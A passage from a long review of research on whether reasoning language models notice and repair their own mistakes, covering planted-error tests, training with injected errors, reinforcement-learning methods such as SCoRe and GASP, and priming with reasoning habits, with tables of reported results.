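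Phan and colleagues propose that the models detect the error internally without mentioning it. They considered whether the models instead remembered the answers from training, or ignored the trace and solved the problem again from the question. Silent recovery also occurred on newly written problems, which is evidence against memorization. It continued when the experimenters hid the question and when they made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above", which is evidence against solving the problem again.

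These checks rule out the simplest explanations, but the altered trace still contained most of the numbers needed. A model that wrote out the calculation again while summarising it could get 3 + 4 right without detecting the error. Redoing a step would be enough to repair a slip, as it was for some models in Li's review test.

Evidence from the models' internal activity makes it more plausible that they detect errors. Phan and colleagues measured the average difference in this activity between writing a right answer after wrong reasoning and writing one after right reasoning. The words most closely associated with the difference included "Wait", "Nope" and "However". Adding the difference to the models' activity raised the share of errors they found in other solutions by about five percentage points on one test. On school problems with planted errors, adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy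 from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. The gains on ordinary problems were mostly small.

### A wrong line of thought

A learned pattern is more likely to send a whole solution in the wrong direction than to alter one number. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, came closer to this by starting models off with longer passages of unhelpful reasoning. They used four kinds:

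- rambling with no content
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly different question
- a wrong solution to the right question, written by a weaker model

The third kind resembles the mistake in the goat puzzle. In one problem, the task is to find p(8) for a polynomial p of degree 5, but the inserted reasoning calculates p(6) for a polynomial of degree 3. Every step may be sound, even though the steps solve the wrong problem.

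Five models distilled from R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, first judged such passages separately from their own reasoning. They were good at identifying every kind except wrong solutions, and the larger models recognised unrelated reasoning almost perfectly. When the same passages formed the beginning of a model's own trace, accuracy fell for every kind, by as much as 92%. The models continued reasoning that belonged to a different question, even though they could recognise it as unrelated.

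Yang and colleagues read 30 responses in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after a short unrelated opening. In 28 of them, the model carried on in the style of that opening. It reconsidered something at least once in 29 of the 30, but only details within the wrong line of thought, and it never noticed that it was solving the wrong problem.

Telling the models to look out for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Ending the inserted passage with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the passage was a wrong solution or a complete solution to a slightly different question. Even then, accuracy was at most about half of what it was without an inserted passage. Adding "Wait" had closed most of the gap in Tsui's test, but Tsui planted errors in solutions to the question the model was asked, and some of those questions were trivial.

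Larger models were no better at recovering from a short unrelated opening. The smallest of the five did 1.3 times as well as the largest, and Yang and colleagues saw similar patterns in two other model families.

### Restating the question, and what distilled models inherit

Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, interrupted each of 15 reasoning models with a passage the model had written about a different question. On math questions that every model had solved in all eight of its uninterrupted attempts, the average success rate after the interruption was 74.9%.

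Higher scores on ordinary tests did not predict recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average mathematics score of the 15 models, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

The interruption did the most harm at the start of a trace, before the model had written anything. Models usually open by restating the question. When Li and Goyal left that first paragraph in place before the interruption, the average recovery rate rose above 83.5% for 13 of the 15 models. The exceptions were AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B, the latter trained on only 817 examples. The restatement contains no new information, but it seems to give the model something to return to.

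To find out what causes poor recovery, Li and Goyal trained small Qwen2.5 models on traces from three teachers, using only traces that led to correct answers. The students scored about the same on ordinary problems, but those trained on traces from AM-Thinking-32B recovered significantly less often than the others. Distilled models can therefore inherit poor recovery even from examples with correct answers, presumably because they copy a style of reasoning that rarely backtracks.

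Reinforcement learning then raised these students' recovery by 15 to 29 percentage points and closed the gap. Li and Goyal suggest that it exposes a model to its own failed attempts, while imitation exposes it only to successful ones. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee recovery, however, because AM-Thinking's training had included it.

They also ran the test in reverse, giving each model the beginning of a stronger model's correct solution to problems that ten of the models solved at most once in eight tries. None then solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics problems that all ten found hard. On each model's own set of hard problems, about 19% of the inserted beginnings already contained the answer, but models often rejected it and switched to incorrect reasoning. A test that inserts only errors would not reveal these false alarms.

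### A history of errors

The tests so far plant one error or one misleading passage. Sinha and colleagues' running-total task instead filled the conversation with wrong totals, which led ordinary models to make more new mistakes. The scoring checked only whether the latest addition was right, so it did not penalise a model for inheriting a wrong total.

Larger models were also less accurate when the history contained errors. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after 100 turns, whereas smaller ones lost accuracy as the conversation grew. Sinha and colleagues suggest that errors in the history lower accuracy because of the same tendency that lets a model pick up a task from a few examples. A model continues the pattern in its context, and here the pattern includes mistakes.

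Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and asking them to verify their answers removed only part of it. Deleting the earlier turns helped.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons why Qwen3 models are immune when reasoning is switched on. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to continue whatever text they see and more likely to work toward solving the task. Or the models may benefit because the software drops their earlier traces from the conversation, so they start each turn afresh. The second explanation is plausible because deleting earlier turns was also effective. If it is right, the immunity may not extend to errors within a single long trace, where the earlier text remains in the context.

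### Why planted errors are easier than a model's own

A model would almost never make a planted error such as "3 + 4 = 6" by itself. What it has learned about addition favours 7, so it can recover by doing what it would normally do. In the goat puzzle, the learned pattern favours the wrong answer, so the model's normal behaviour would repeat the error. Nearly all planted errors, even large ones, are slips like the addition error. Yang and colleagues' near-miss questions have the form of a systematic error, but the model would not have misread the question by itself.

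Two of the studies also looked at errors that nobody had planted. When Phan and colleagues let their models reason undisturbed, the trace ended wrong but the final answer was right in at most 1.9% of all problems. Their counts imply that the models recovered in 0% to 11% of the cases where the trace ended wrong. By contrast, when errors were planted in school mathematics problems, the distilled models silently recovered in more than half of all cases.

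Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Like review tests, these samples leave out the errors that a model had already fixed, so they understate how well models correct themselves overall. But longer reasoning would have to overcome the errors that remain, and the models did badly on these even when the errors appeared to be someone else's. Tsui accordingly describes the 64.5% blind spot as a product of the controlled design, not an estimate of how often models fail in use.

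A better test would plant errors to which the model itself assigns a high probability, because these would be much closer to systematic errors. Silver and colleagues suggest choosing wrong continuations this way, but they could not do so because the services they used did not provide the probabilities.

### Removing the reasoning behind a wrong answer

*AhaPro*, the picture-puzzle benchmark from the previous section, avoids the problem by intervening on errors that the models made themselves. It finds points where a model has a wrong answer in mind and has just noticed that something conflicts with it. It then either keeps the earlier reasoning or removes it, leaving only the puzzle and a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict. It also either lets the model continue once or takes three independent continuations and has the model choose among the answers.

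| Outcome | Qwen 3.7 Plus, reasoning kept | Qwen 3.7 Plus, reasoning removed | Qwen 3.8 Max, reasoning kept | Qwen 3.8 Max, reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One continuation: kept the wrong answer | 34 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 21 of 44 | 4 of 44 |
| One continuation: reached the right answer | 6 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 5 of 44 | 7 of 44 |
| Three continuations: right answer among them | 8 of 60 | 16 of 60 | 9 of 44 | 9 of 44 |
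| Three continuations: chose the right answer | 7 of 60 | 10 of 60 | 9 of 44 | 9 of 44 |

Earlier reasoning led the models to keep their wrong answers, even after they had identified a conflict. Removing that reasoning made them change their answers far more often, but usually to another wrong answer. Removing the reasoning also caused more errors in a comparison group where the model's answer had been right. The experiment is small, and the three continuations used more computation than the single one.

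For Qwen 3.7 Plus, removing the reasoning doubled the number of puzzles with the right answer among three attempts, to 16. The model failed to choose the right answer in 6 of those 16, so it ended with no more right answers than a single fresh attempt produced. In the other 44 puzzles, none of the three attempts contained the right answer. Some of these failures probably began with a misread picture, and more reasoning would not have supplied the missing facts. In a separate test on 100 puzzles, *AhaPro* gave three models a written description of the image, and their accuracy rose by 10 to 16 percentage points.

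## Experiments that train models to correct themselves

Models may be bad at correcting their own errors because they have had little training in doing so. Researchers can test this by training one copy of a model to correct errors and comparing it with a copy that lacks this training. The results have depended largely on how closely the errors used in training resemble those the model makes when generating text on its own.

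### Why ordinary training gives little practice in repair

During pre-training, a model predicts each token in a document from the tokens that came before it. If it would have written a wrong digit, the algorithm adjusts the weights, but the model still predicts the next token from the correct digit. This procedure, called *teacher forcing*, is fast because the model can learn from every token of a document at once without writing the document itself. As a result, the model never has to continue from its own mistake.

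An essay on LessWrong, *llms are trained to assume their output is perfect*, compares next-word training to a job adding one word at a time to a half-finished mathematical proof. Whatever the worker guesses, the proof always comes back with a flawless beginning. Then the boss asks for whole proofs from scratch. Training scores can therefore look too good, because they measure each prediction separately and miss the compounding of errors that LeCun described. The author suspects that models rely too heavily on their own text because the text they saw in training was always correct, but calls this explanation speculative.

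Documents rarely show a correction either, because people who notice a mistake in an article delete it, as Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Physics of Language Models*. A model also learns to accept what other people write, since accepting an unfamiliar claim in a textbook usually helps it predict the next sentence. When the model invents a claim itself, the same habit leads it to treat the invention as evidence. Developers then train it to answer like an expert, and experts seldom take back what they have just written. This explanation is an argument rather than a measurement. It cannot be complete, because in Tsui's tests, adding "Wait" made ordinary models correct most planted errors, which means they had already learned something about correction.

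Lack of practice may not be the only problem. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) distinguish two kinds of failure. In the first, a model has learned to predict each next step almost perfectly but still makes mistakes when it generates from its own earlier output. Software that checks and backtracks might correct those mistakes. In the second, teacher forcing has failed to teach the right prediction, which they argue can happen on some tasks. Backtracking would then return the model to an earlier step, where it would make the same wrong prediction again.

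### Putting wrong steps into the training text

Ye and colleagues trained models from scratch on computer-generated word problems to test whether corrections in the training text would help. A typical problem relates the numbers of bags, rooms and schools to one another and asks for one of them. The solution works out one quantity at a time, each from quantities already known. To keep the arithmetic easy, the numbers wrap around at 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7. The main remaining mistake is starting on a quantity before working out everything it depends on.

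The program that generated the solutions could plant this mistake at will. Before each step it inserted, with a fixed probability, the name of a quantity that was not ready, then a marker for going back, then the right step. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so those that saw more errors saw fewer problems. Their accuracy was as follows:

| Chance of a planted error before each step | Problems with 23 operations | Problems with 32 operations | Average over all tests |
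|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 83.9% | 86.9% | 93.3% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| 40% | 90.6% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 97.5% |

The problems in the two middle columns were longer than any in training, where problems had at most 15 operations for the first of these columns and 21 for the second.

Even at a planted-error rate of 20% in the training text, the models went back to correct a mistake fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Four in five steps in that text were right at the first attempt, so a right step remained the most likely continuation. Excluding the wrong names from what the models learned to predict made little difference.

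Ye and colleagues compared this training with two ways of helping a model that had seen only correct solutions. *Beam search* follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable. With 32 continuations, accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose only from about 78% to 79%. In the other method, a detector checked the model's internal activity after each step, and software resampled the step if the detector found an error. Accuracy reached about 80% with this method, compared with up to 95% for models trained on errors.

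The detector was right about 99% of the time over all steps, but this figure is misleading because most steps are right. When the model had made a mistake, the detector found it in the model's internal activity only about 60% of the time. Better detection would not have closed the gap, because accuracy was still only 86% to 87% with an infallible detector and up to 50 retries per solution. The model often sampled another wrong step, as expected if the same faulty calculation produces each try. An earlier study in the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), supports this explanation. It found that many of these models' mistakes were systematic, and that some were visible in a model's internal activity before it had written its first step.

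### Why a later correction course may not be enough

Developers would prefer to teach correction to a finished model, since pre-training is expensive. The full version of Ye and colleagues' study, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), tried this with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them. The models had trained only on correct solutions, and the fine-tuning text contained planted errors at a rate of 20%. Average accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 85.2% to 92.9%, depending on the settings. The original model scored 91.8% before fine-tuning, and a model that saw the errors from the start of training scored 96.2%.

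Detection was much easier to add than correction, and a very small adjustment to the model was enough to produce the detector described above. Ye and colleagues conjecture that correction is harder because the model has to change its internal calculation to find an alternative, whereas detection only requires reading a signal that is already there. Fine-tuning all the weights did teach correction and reached 96.9%, but it took as much additional text as the original pre-training. They recommend including mistakes and corrections in pre-training and strongly discourage leaving them to fine-tuning. That advice goes beyond their evidence, which comes from one artificial task and does not include reinforcement learning.

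They also tried errors that can be generated without understanding the problem. In the simplest version, a program takes a correct solution and inserts the name of some later quantity as if it were a mistake. At a rate of 10%, this raised average accuracy to 95.5%, about as much as genuine errors did. At 50%, accuracy fell to 74.6%, whereas genuine errors at that rate had given the best result. This is probably because a later quantity can sometimes already be computed, so the model learns to reject correct steps.

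### Planted errors that do not carry over

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) challenge this approach most directly in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They took their idea from self-driving cars. A driving program trained only on perfect driving drifted until it straddled the edge of its lane. Its developers fixed this by shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the program to steer back.

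Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, to multiply four-digit numbers and to solve Sudoku puzzles on a 4×4 grid. One copy of each model saw only correct solutions. The other saw a mixture in which a fifth of the solutions contained one to four errors. Each error replaced a right step with three parts:

1. a wrong step, such as 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252
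2. the words "Ah! I made a mistake"
3. the right step, here 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252

The training algorithm *masked* the wrong step, which means the model could read it but got no reward for predicting it. The model was rewarded only for predicting the admission of the error and the right step.

To plant realistic errors, the researchers studied the mistakes that fine-tuned models made in multiplication and imitated them, including carries that go wrong when a column adds up to 9 or 10. To check the imitation, they collected 100 traces with real errors from each model and generated 10,000 planted errors for each spot where a real one had occurred. These included the model's exact wrong step in 95% to 99% of cases.

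Wu and colleagues measured correction by cutting a solution off just after its first error and letting the error-trained copy continue. They counted an error as recognised if the model flagged it in the next step. Gemma recognised 83% of planted errors in multiplication but only 20% of real ones, even though the planted errors had covered 99% of its real ones. The drop was largest in Sudoku, where Qwen recognised 94% of planted errors and 8% of real ones. Wu and colleagues did not measure coverage for Sudoku, so the Gemma result is the better evidence that covering real errors is not enough for a model to recognise them.

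Recognising an error did not guarantee that the model would correct it, either. In multiplication, Qwen still recognised 78% of real errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of planted ones. When it failed to correct a real error, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time. Sampling with more randomness made little difference.

The final answers improved little. Accuracy rose by less than 5% in multiplication, and in Sudoku it rose by roughly 10% for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma. Wu and colleagues had at first suspected that multiplication was a poor test because checking a product is about as hard as computing it, so they added Sudoku, where a move is easy to check against the row, column and block. The models still missed most of their real errors in Sudoku.

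A planted error and a real one can be different for the model even when their digits are identical. The program planted errors at random places, mostly where the model would have calculated correctly. The model could therefore learn to flag any step that disagreed with its own calculation. That rule works on planted errors but misses real ones, which the model's own calculation produced. Wu and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but this explanation fits both the errors the model missed and those it repeated.

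Their measurement has two weaknesses. It doesn't count corrections that come later in the solution, and at least one of their examples includes one. The "real" errors also came from the copy trained only on correct solutions, not from the copy being tested. Neither weakness could easily explain a fall from 94% to 8%.

### Why both studies can be right

The two studies involve different kinds of mistakes. In Ye and colleagues' problems, nearly every mistake consists of starting on a quantity too early, so any planted mistake closely resembles the model's own. The model also corrects the mistake as soon as it has named the quantity, before calculating anything. In multiplication, the model has already done a sum wrong and has to do it differently to correct the mistake.

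The amount and timing of the training also differ. Ye and colleagues included corrections throughout their models' training, while Wu and colleagues took finished models and trained them for 10,000 short steps. Ye and colleagues had also found that a finished model learns to correct itself only after very heavy retraining, so the two studies agree on this point.

Ye and colleagues measured whether the final answer was right, while Wu and colleagues also checked whether the model caught a given error. Ye and colleagues' models rarely went back unless the planted-error rate was very high, so much of their gain may have come from choosing better first steps. From a planted error followed by a marker for going back, a model can learn that some quantity is not ready yet, which correct solutions never state. Training of this kind could therefore raise accuracy a good deal without making a model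 much better at correcting its errors. This is consistent with the problems the models still got wrong, where they went back repeatedly and failed anyway.

### Practice on the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model trains on text it wrote itself. If an attempt contains an error but recovers and reaches the right answer, the reward makes both the error and the recovery more probable, because every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. The error becomes rarer only to the extent that other attempts containing it fail, or attempts without it succeed. Training therefore does little to remove a mistake from which the model always recovers.

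SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to train correction in this way. According to *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), Kumar and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning on written-out corrections suffers from a mismatch between the errors in the data and the model's own, and from *behavior collapse*, in which the model settles into a fixed routine that satisfies the training objective without correcting anything. For example, it might put its best answer first and repeat it when asked to revise, or announce a correction whether or not there was an error.

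SCoRe uses reinforcement learning in both of its stages, first to prepare the model and then for the main training. The preparation matters because a model that already only repeats its answers produces no successful revisions to reward. SCoRe trains the model to revise its answer in a further turn, which is closer to the kind of review Huang and colleagues tested than to spontaneous correction within a trace.

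DeepSeek-R1-Zero made the stronger claim plausible in 2025. It began to reconsider and check its work although its rewards depended only on final answers and format. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, call such behavior largely a by-product of training for right answers. The model may well succeed more often when it checks its work, but the reward cannot distinguish an attempt in which it found an error from one in which it wrote "wait" and then took a step it would have taken anyway.

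Self-correction learned as a by-product was also fragile in the small models that Li and colleagues tested. They took school mathematics problems that each model had solved in all four attempts, replaced part of a correct reasoning trace with a plausible but misleading passage, and let the model continue. The four models, including one distilled from R1, reached the right answer only 12% to 15% of the time. Silver and colleagues had measured 89% for the full R1, but they planted a different kind of error.

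### Training against an opponent

Li and colleagues then trained the missing ability with a method they call GASP, in which one model plays two roles. As the polluter, it receives part of a correct solution and rewrites the next passage, about a tenth of the trace, to make it misleading. As the agent, it continues from the altered text. The agent earns a reward if its final answer is right; otherwise the polluter does. As the agent gets harder to mislead, the polluter has to write more effective misleading passages.

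At first the agent almost never recovers, which leaves reinforcement learning with little to work on. If an attempt recovers with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* attempts contains at least one recovery is

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of including at least one success. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, the group's chance is under 2%. Even a group with one success gives an unreliable training signal, because the update depends on whatever that single attempt happened to do.

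GASP gets around this by showing the model the original passage beside the altered one, so it can see what was changed, and asking for a short repair. It then trains the model to write that repair when only the altered passage is visible. Repairs written by the model itself worked better than repairs by GPT-5, a much stronger model. Li and colleagues explain that the model would hardly ever have written GPT-5's repairs on its own, so imitating them required larger changes to its weights. Those changes also did more damage to its answers on unrelated questions.

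Table entries give the results before and after training, all on school mathematics:

| Model | Recovery after a misleading passage | Own wrong answers fixed on review | Accuracy with no interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4% → 95.6% | 0.2% → 6.1% | 58.7% → 70.3% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3% → 98.6% | 0.2% → 8.2% | 67.9% → 72.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8% → 98.2% | 2.3% → 9.3% | 77.2% → 82.9% |
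| Qwen3-8B | 14.7% → 98.7% | 4.2% → 10.7% | 84.9% → 93.7% |

GPT-5 wrote the misleading passages for this test, so the models had not merely learned to recognize misleading text they had written themselves. Without the guided repairs, the recovery rate was only 34% to 44%.

The second column matters most for learned patterns because it shows that models that recovered almost perfectly from planted errors still failed to fix about nine in ten of their own wrong answers. For Qwen3-8B, which got 6.3% of the problems wrong after training, a fix rate of 10.7% would raise accuracy by only about 0.7 percentage points. Selection explains part of this gap, as in other review tests, and the gains in the last column may include errors that the models corrected before they answered. But GASP by design trained only on problems that the model could already solve reliably, so it gave no practice on problems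 where a systematic error makes the model fail every time.

### Correcting single steps

A reward for the final answer does not tell a model which step went wrong. Self-Fix Step-DPO, the method introduced in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs*, trains on individual steps instead. In the first stage, the model sees the correct beginning of a solution and learns to prefer the right next step to a wrong one. In the second, it sees the same beginning with the wrong step already in place, and learns to prefer an admission followed by the right step to a continuation that ignores the error. The second stage minimises

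−log σ(β · (Δ_fix − Δ_ignore))

Each Δ is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the trained model gives that continuation and the probability a frozen copy gives it. The function σ converts the difference between the Δs into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly that difference counts. The loss shrinks as the model shifts probability from the continuation that ignores the error to the one that fixes it.

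In one example problem, a custodian has five eight-hour days to clean 80 classrooms, which take 15 minutes each, and the task is to find the percentage of the day spent cleaning. A Qwen model divided the 20 hours of cleaning by a single eight-hour day and got 250%. It detected that this was impossible and looked for the mistake, but failed to locate or repair it and got 250% again and again. The trained version also repeated the wrong answer at first, but then accounted for all five days, divided the 20 hours by 40 and got 50%.

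Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, average accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points on competition mathematics and 0.7 on school mathematics. Adding GPT-4o's explanations of each error raised the gains to 1.4 and 0.9. Some gains on unfamiliar problems were much larger, but they came mostly from the first stage. On Chinese university entrance questions, for instance, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 57.4% to 67.0% after it learned to prefer right steps, and to 68.3% after it learned to correct wrong ones. The wrong steps came from one fixed collection rather than each model's own attempts, which may be one reason the second stage added so little.

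When a Qwen2-7B model was trained in correction without the first stage, its score in competition mathematics fell slightly, from 53.9% to 53.1%. Apparently a model needs to be fairly good at telling right steps from wrong ones before practice in correction helps it.

Catching more errors did not mean solving more problems. The study compared its method with two earlier ones, LEMMA and S²R, using the same Llama model:

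| Training | Wrong steps flagged | Competition mathematics | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | not given | 50.4% | 86.2% |
| LEMMA | 49.9% | 48.5% | 83.3% |
| S²R | 54.6% | 48.7% | 84.4% |
| Self-Fix Step-DPO | 33.2% | 51.0% | 86.7% |
| The same with explanations | 35.9% | 51.7% | 87.1% |

The two methods that flagged the most errors made the model less accurate. The study attributes this to excessive correction, in which a model follows a template instead of responding to real errors. The break-even formula for review would predict this loss of accuracy if the models raised many false alarms, but the study did not count them directly.

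### Training corrections back into the model

In all of these methods, a model may still start out wrong and then recover. In the last step of Sotala's argument, developers train the model on the corrected results so that it gets such cases right the first time. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Step Back to Leap Forward* with Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 36 from 25, 8, 5 and 2.

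They first trained small Llama models on equal amounts of complete solutions and texts that contained the correct beginning of a solution, a wrong move (masked) and a marker for going back. When the 1-billion-parameter model simply wrote down its most likely answer, it scored 28.9%, compared with 28.6% for a copy trained only on complete solutions. Wu and colleagues' models, which were also trained on planted errors, showed similarly little improvement.

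The marker became useful when software filtered the model's attempts with it. The software sampled up to 32 continuations, removed any that contained the marker, and chose the remaining one to which the model gave the highest probability. This raised accuracy to 70.7%. Letting the software also take some rejected attempts back one step and try again raised it to 73.5%, so most of the gain came from discarding bad attempts. The 3-billion-parameter model did worse than the smaller one, at 64.1%, and it is unclear why.

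Yang and colleagues then trained the model on the correct solutions that this search had found, and repeated the cycle three times. After the first round, the model's immediate answers were about 40 percentage points more accurate than before, nearly matching the search, and by the third round they were more accurate than the search. The immediate answers involve no search or backtracking, so the model must have become better at choosing its moves. This is the change in the first answer that Sotala had hoped for, although it was shown on only one game.

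The model learned only from the cleaned-up solutions, without the detours that led to them. It made fewer errors, so it did not need to become better at noticing them. The procedure relied on a program that checked which solutions were correct. Without that filter, training would have reinforced any wrong answer that the model consistently approved.

GASP uses a more recent version of the same idea. The model writes a repair while it can see the correct passage, then learns to produce the repair without that help. After this training, its undisturbed first answers are more accurate by 4.5 to 11.6 percentage points. Those answers still come with a reasoning trace, so the gain does not show whether the model now avoids its old errors or recovers from them before answering.

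Like reinforcement learning, both methods can train the model only on outputs it has produced at least once, so a mistake it makes on every try will probably remain unless something outside the model supplies the right answer or a hint.

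## Experiments that teach reasoning strategies

Reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a reasoning strategy that a model never uses, so some researchers have taught models strategies before reinforcement learning begins, or described them in the prompt. SCoRe and training on planted errors teach a model to fix a mistake, while strategy training is meant to help it find the right approach at the start, or a better one when the first fails.

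### Four habits in one puzzle

In a version of Countdown that requires using every number exactly once, a player might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. The player tries 25 + 3 + 4 = 32, then checks the rules and sees that the 30 is missing. Checking a result like this is *verification*, and dropping the attempt is *backtracking*. The player then starts from the target and sees that 32 is 8 × 4, so they could make 8 from the other three numbers and multiply by 4. Working from the goal back to what it requires is *backward chaining*, and choosing to make 8 first is *subgoal setting*. Since 30 − 25 + 3 = 8, the solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

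Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied these four habits because each departs from linear reasoning and is easy to recognise in a trace. They chose Countdown because it requires search and planning but little mathematical knowledge.

### Two small models and one game

They trained two similarly sized models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the game with identical reinforcement learning. Both started with similarly low scores, but around step 30 of 250, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Before training, Qwen had shown all four habits more often than Llama, and it verified and backtracked more as its scores improved. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rarely backtracked, so size did not explain the difference.

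To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues *primed* the models by fine-tuning them briefly on example solutions before the reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples. One set showed all four habits, one showed only backtracking, and three each paired backtracking with one other habit. Two control sets contained no reasoning. One had empty traces, and the other had traces of placeholder tokens that matched the length of the traces with all four habits.

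Llama matched or exceeded Qwen after priming with the habits, but reached only about 30–35% after priming with either control set, so longer output alone was not enough. Priming with the empty traces also lowered Qwen's performance, and Qwen stopped exploring the habits.

During reinforcement learning, Llama models primed with all four habits began to verify and backtrack more and use subgoals and backward chaining less. Subgoals and backward chaining persisted when the priming examples had paired them only with backtracking. Every priming set that helped included backtracking, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the other habits would have been enough without it.

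Late in training, Qwen also stopped commenting on its attempts, for example by noting that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. It just tried one solution after another until it found one that worked. This kind of search suits Countdown because there are many combinations to try and each is easy to check. Countdown also has no well-known wrong answer that a model might give instead of the right one. The habits helped the models search, but a model that has learned a misleading pattern must also recognise that it is searching in the wrong place.

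### Why wrong examples worked

Gandhi and colleagues also primed Llama with examples that showed all four habits but ended in wrong answers. The model did as well as it did with correct examples, probably because the two stages of training teach different things. Priming makes the model more likely to test a result, abandon it and try another. A failed solution can still contain a sound check, such as noticing that 31 is not 32. The reward then favours attempts that reach the target, which supplies the information about correctness that the examples lacked.

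Examples from outside Countdown also worked. Verification and backtracking were rare in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical writing. The researchers selected one group of documents that contained these habits and another that had almost none, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups as questions, thoughts and answers. They continued Llama's pre-training on one group or the other, then applied the same reinforcement learning. The model trained on documents with the habits performed comparably to Qwen, while the other improved little. Habits learned from general mathematical text can therefore carry over to a number game, though the two domains are closely related.

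### Structure and content

If rewards are what make wrong examples harmless, such examples should do more damage when no rewards follow. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested this case and found surprisingly little damage. They first showed that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning, raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 16.7% to 56.7%. They then took 4,618 correct mathematics traces from another reasoning model, QwQ, and damaged them in various ways before training on them. These are the average scores on four mathematics tests:

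| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% |
| All sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written-up solution | 49.5% |
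| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

A single AIME question changes the average by about 0.8 points, so the differences among the milder kinds of damage mean little. The difference between damaging the content and damaging the order is much larger. The model learned well from traces full of false arithmetic, as long as some of the digits were right, but gained nothing from correct steps in the wrong order. It presumably knew enough arithmetic already and was learning how one step should depend on another.

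The words associated with self-correction mattered little. Removing every sentence that contained them lowered the score by about three points. A model trained on shuffled steps began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. A model trained on traces with two thirds of their steps deleted used such words 45 times as often as the original model, but scored lower.

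Training on the written-up solutions alone made the model worse, even though they were correct and detailed. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that a model needs to be trained on dead ends and recoveries as well as finished solutions. They acknowledge that deleting steps also shortened the model's answers, which could explain part of the decline.

On problems from mathematics olympiads, one long answer from a trained model did about as well as the best of 2 to 16 answers from the same model before training, as picked by a perfect judge. The long answer thus partly replaced an outside judge. But models that gained little from extra samples also gained little from the training. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight samples and a perfect judge, and training on good traces barely helped it. This is what we would expect if reasoning strategies help a model reach answers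 it can already produce occasionally, but do little when it has no suitable pattern.

### Traces that belong to another problem

Kambhampati's group has the most direct evidence against the idea that a trace helps because of its meaning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that lists each square it considers, with the distance travelled to reach it and an estimate of the distance left. A program can check every line of such a trace, which is practically impossible with pages of English.

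In the "swapped" training set, every maze kept its correct path but came with the trace of a different maze. The models then solved these shares of new mazes:

| Training mazes and traces | Same kind of maze | Mazes from an unfamiliar generator |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops, no traces | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Mazes without loops, correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Mazes without loops, swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% |
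| Cave-like mazes, correct traces | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Cave-like mazes, swapped traces | 89.1% | 95.4% |

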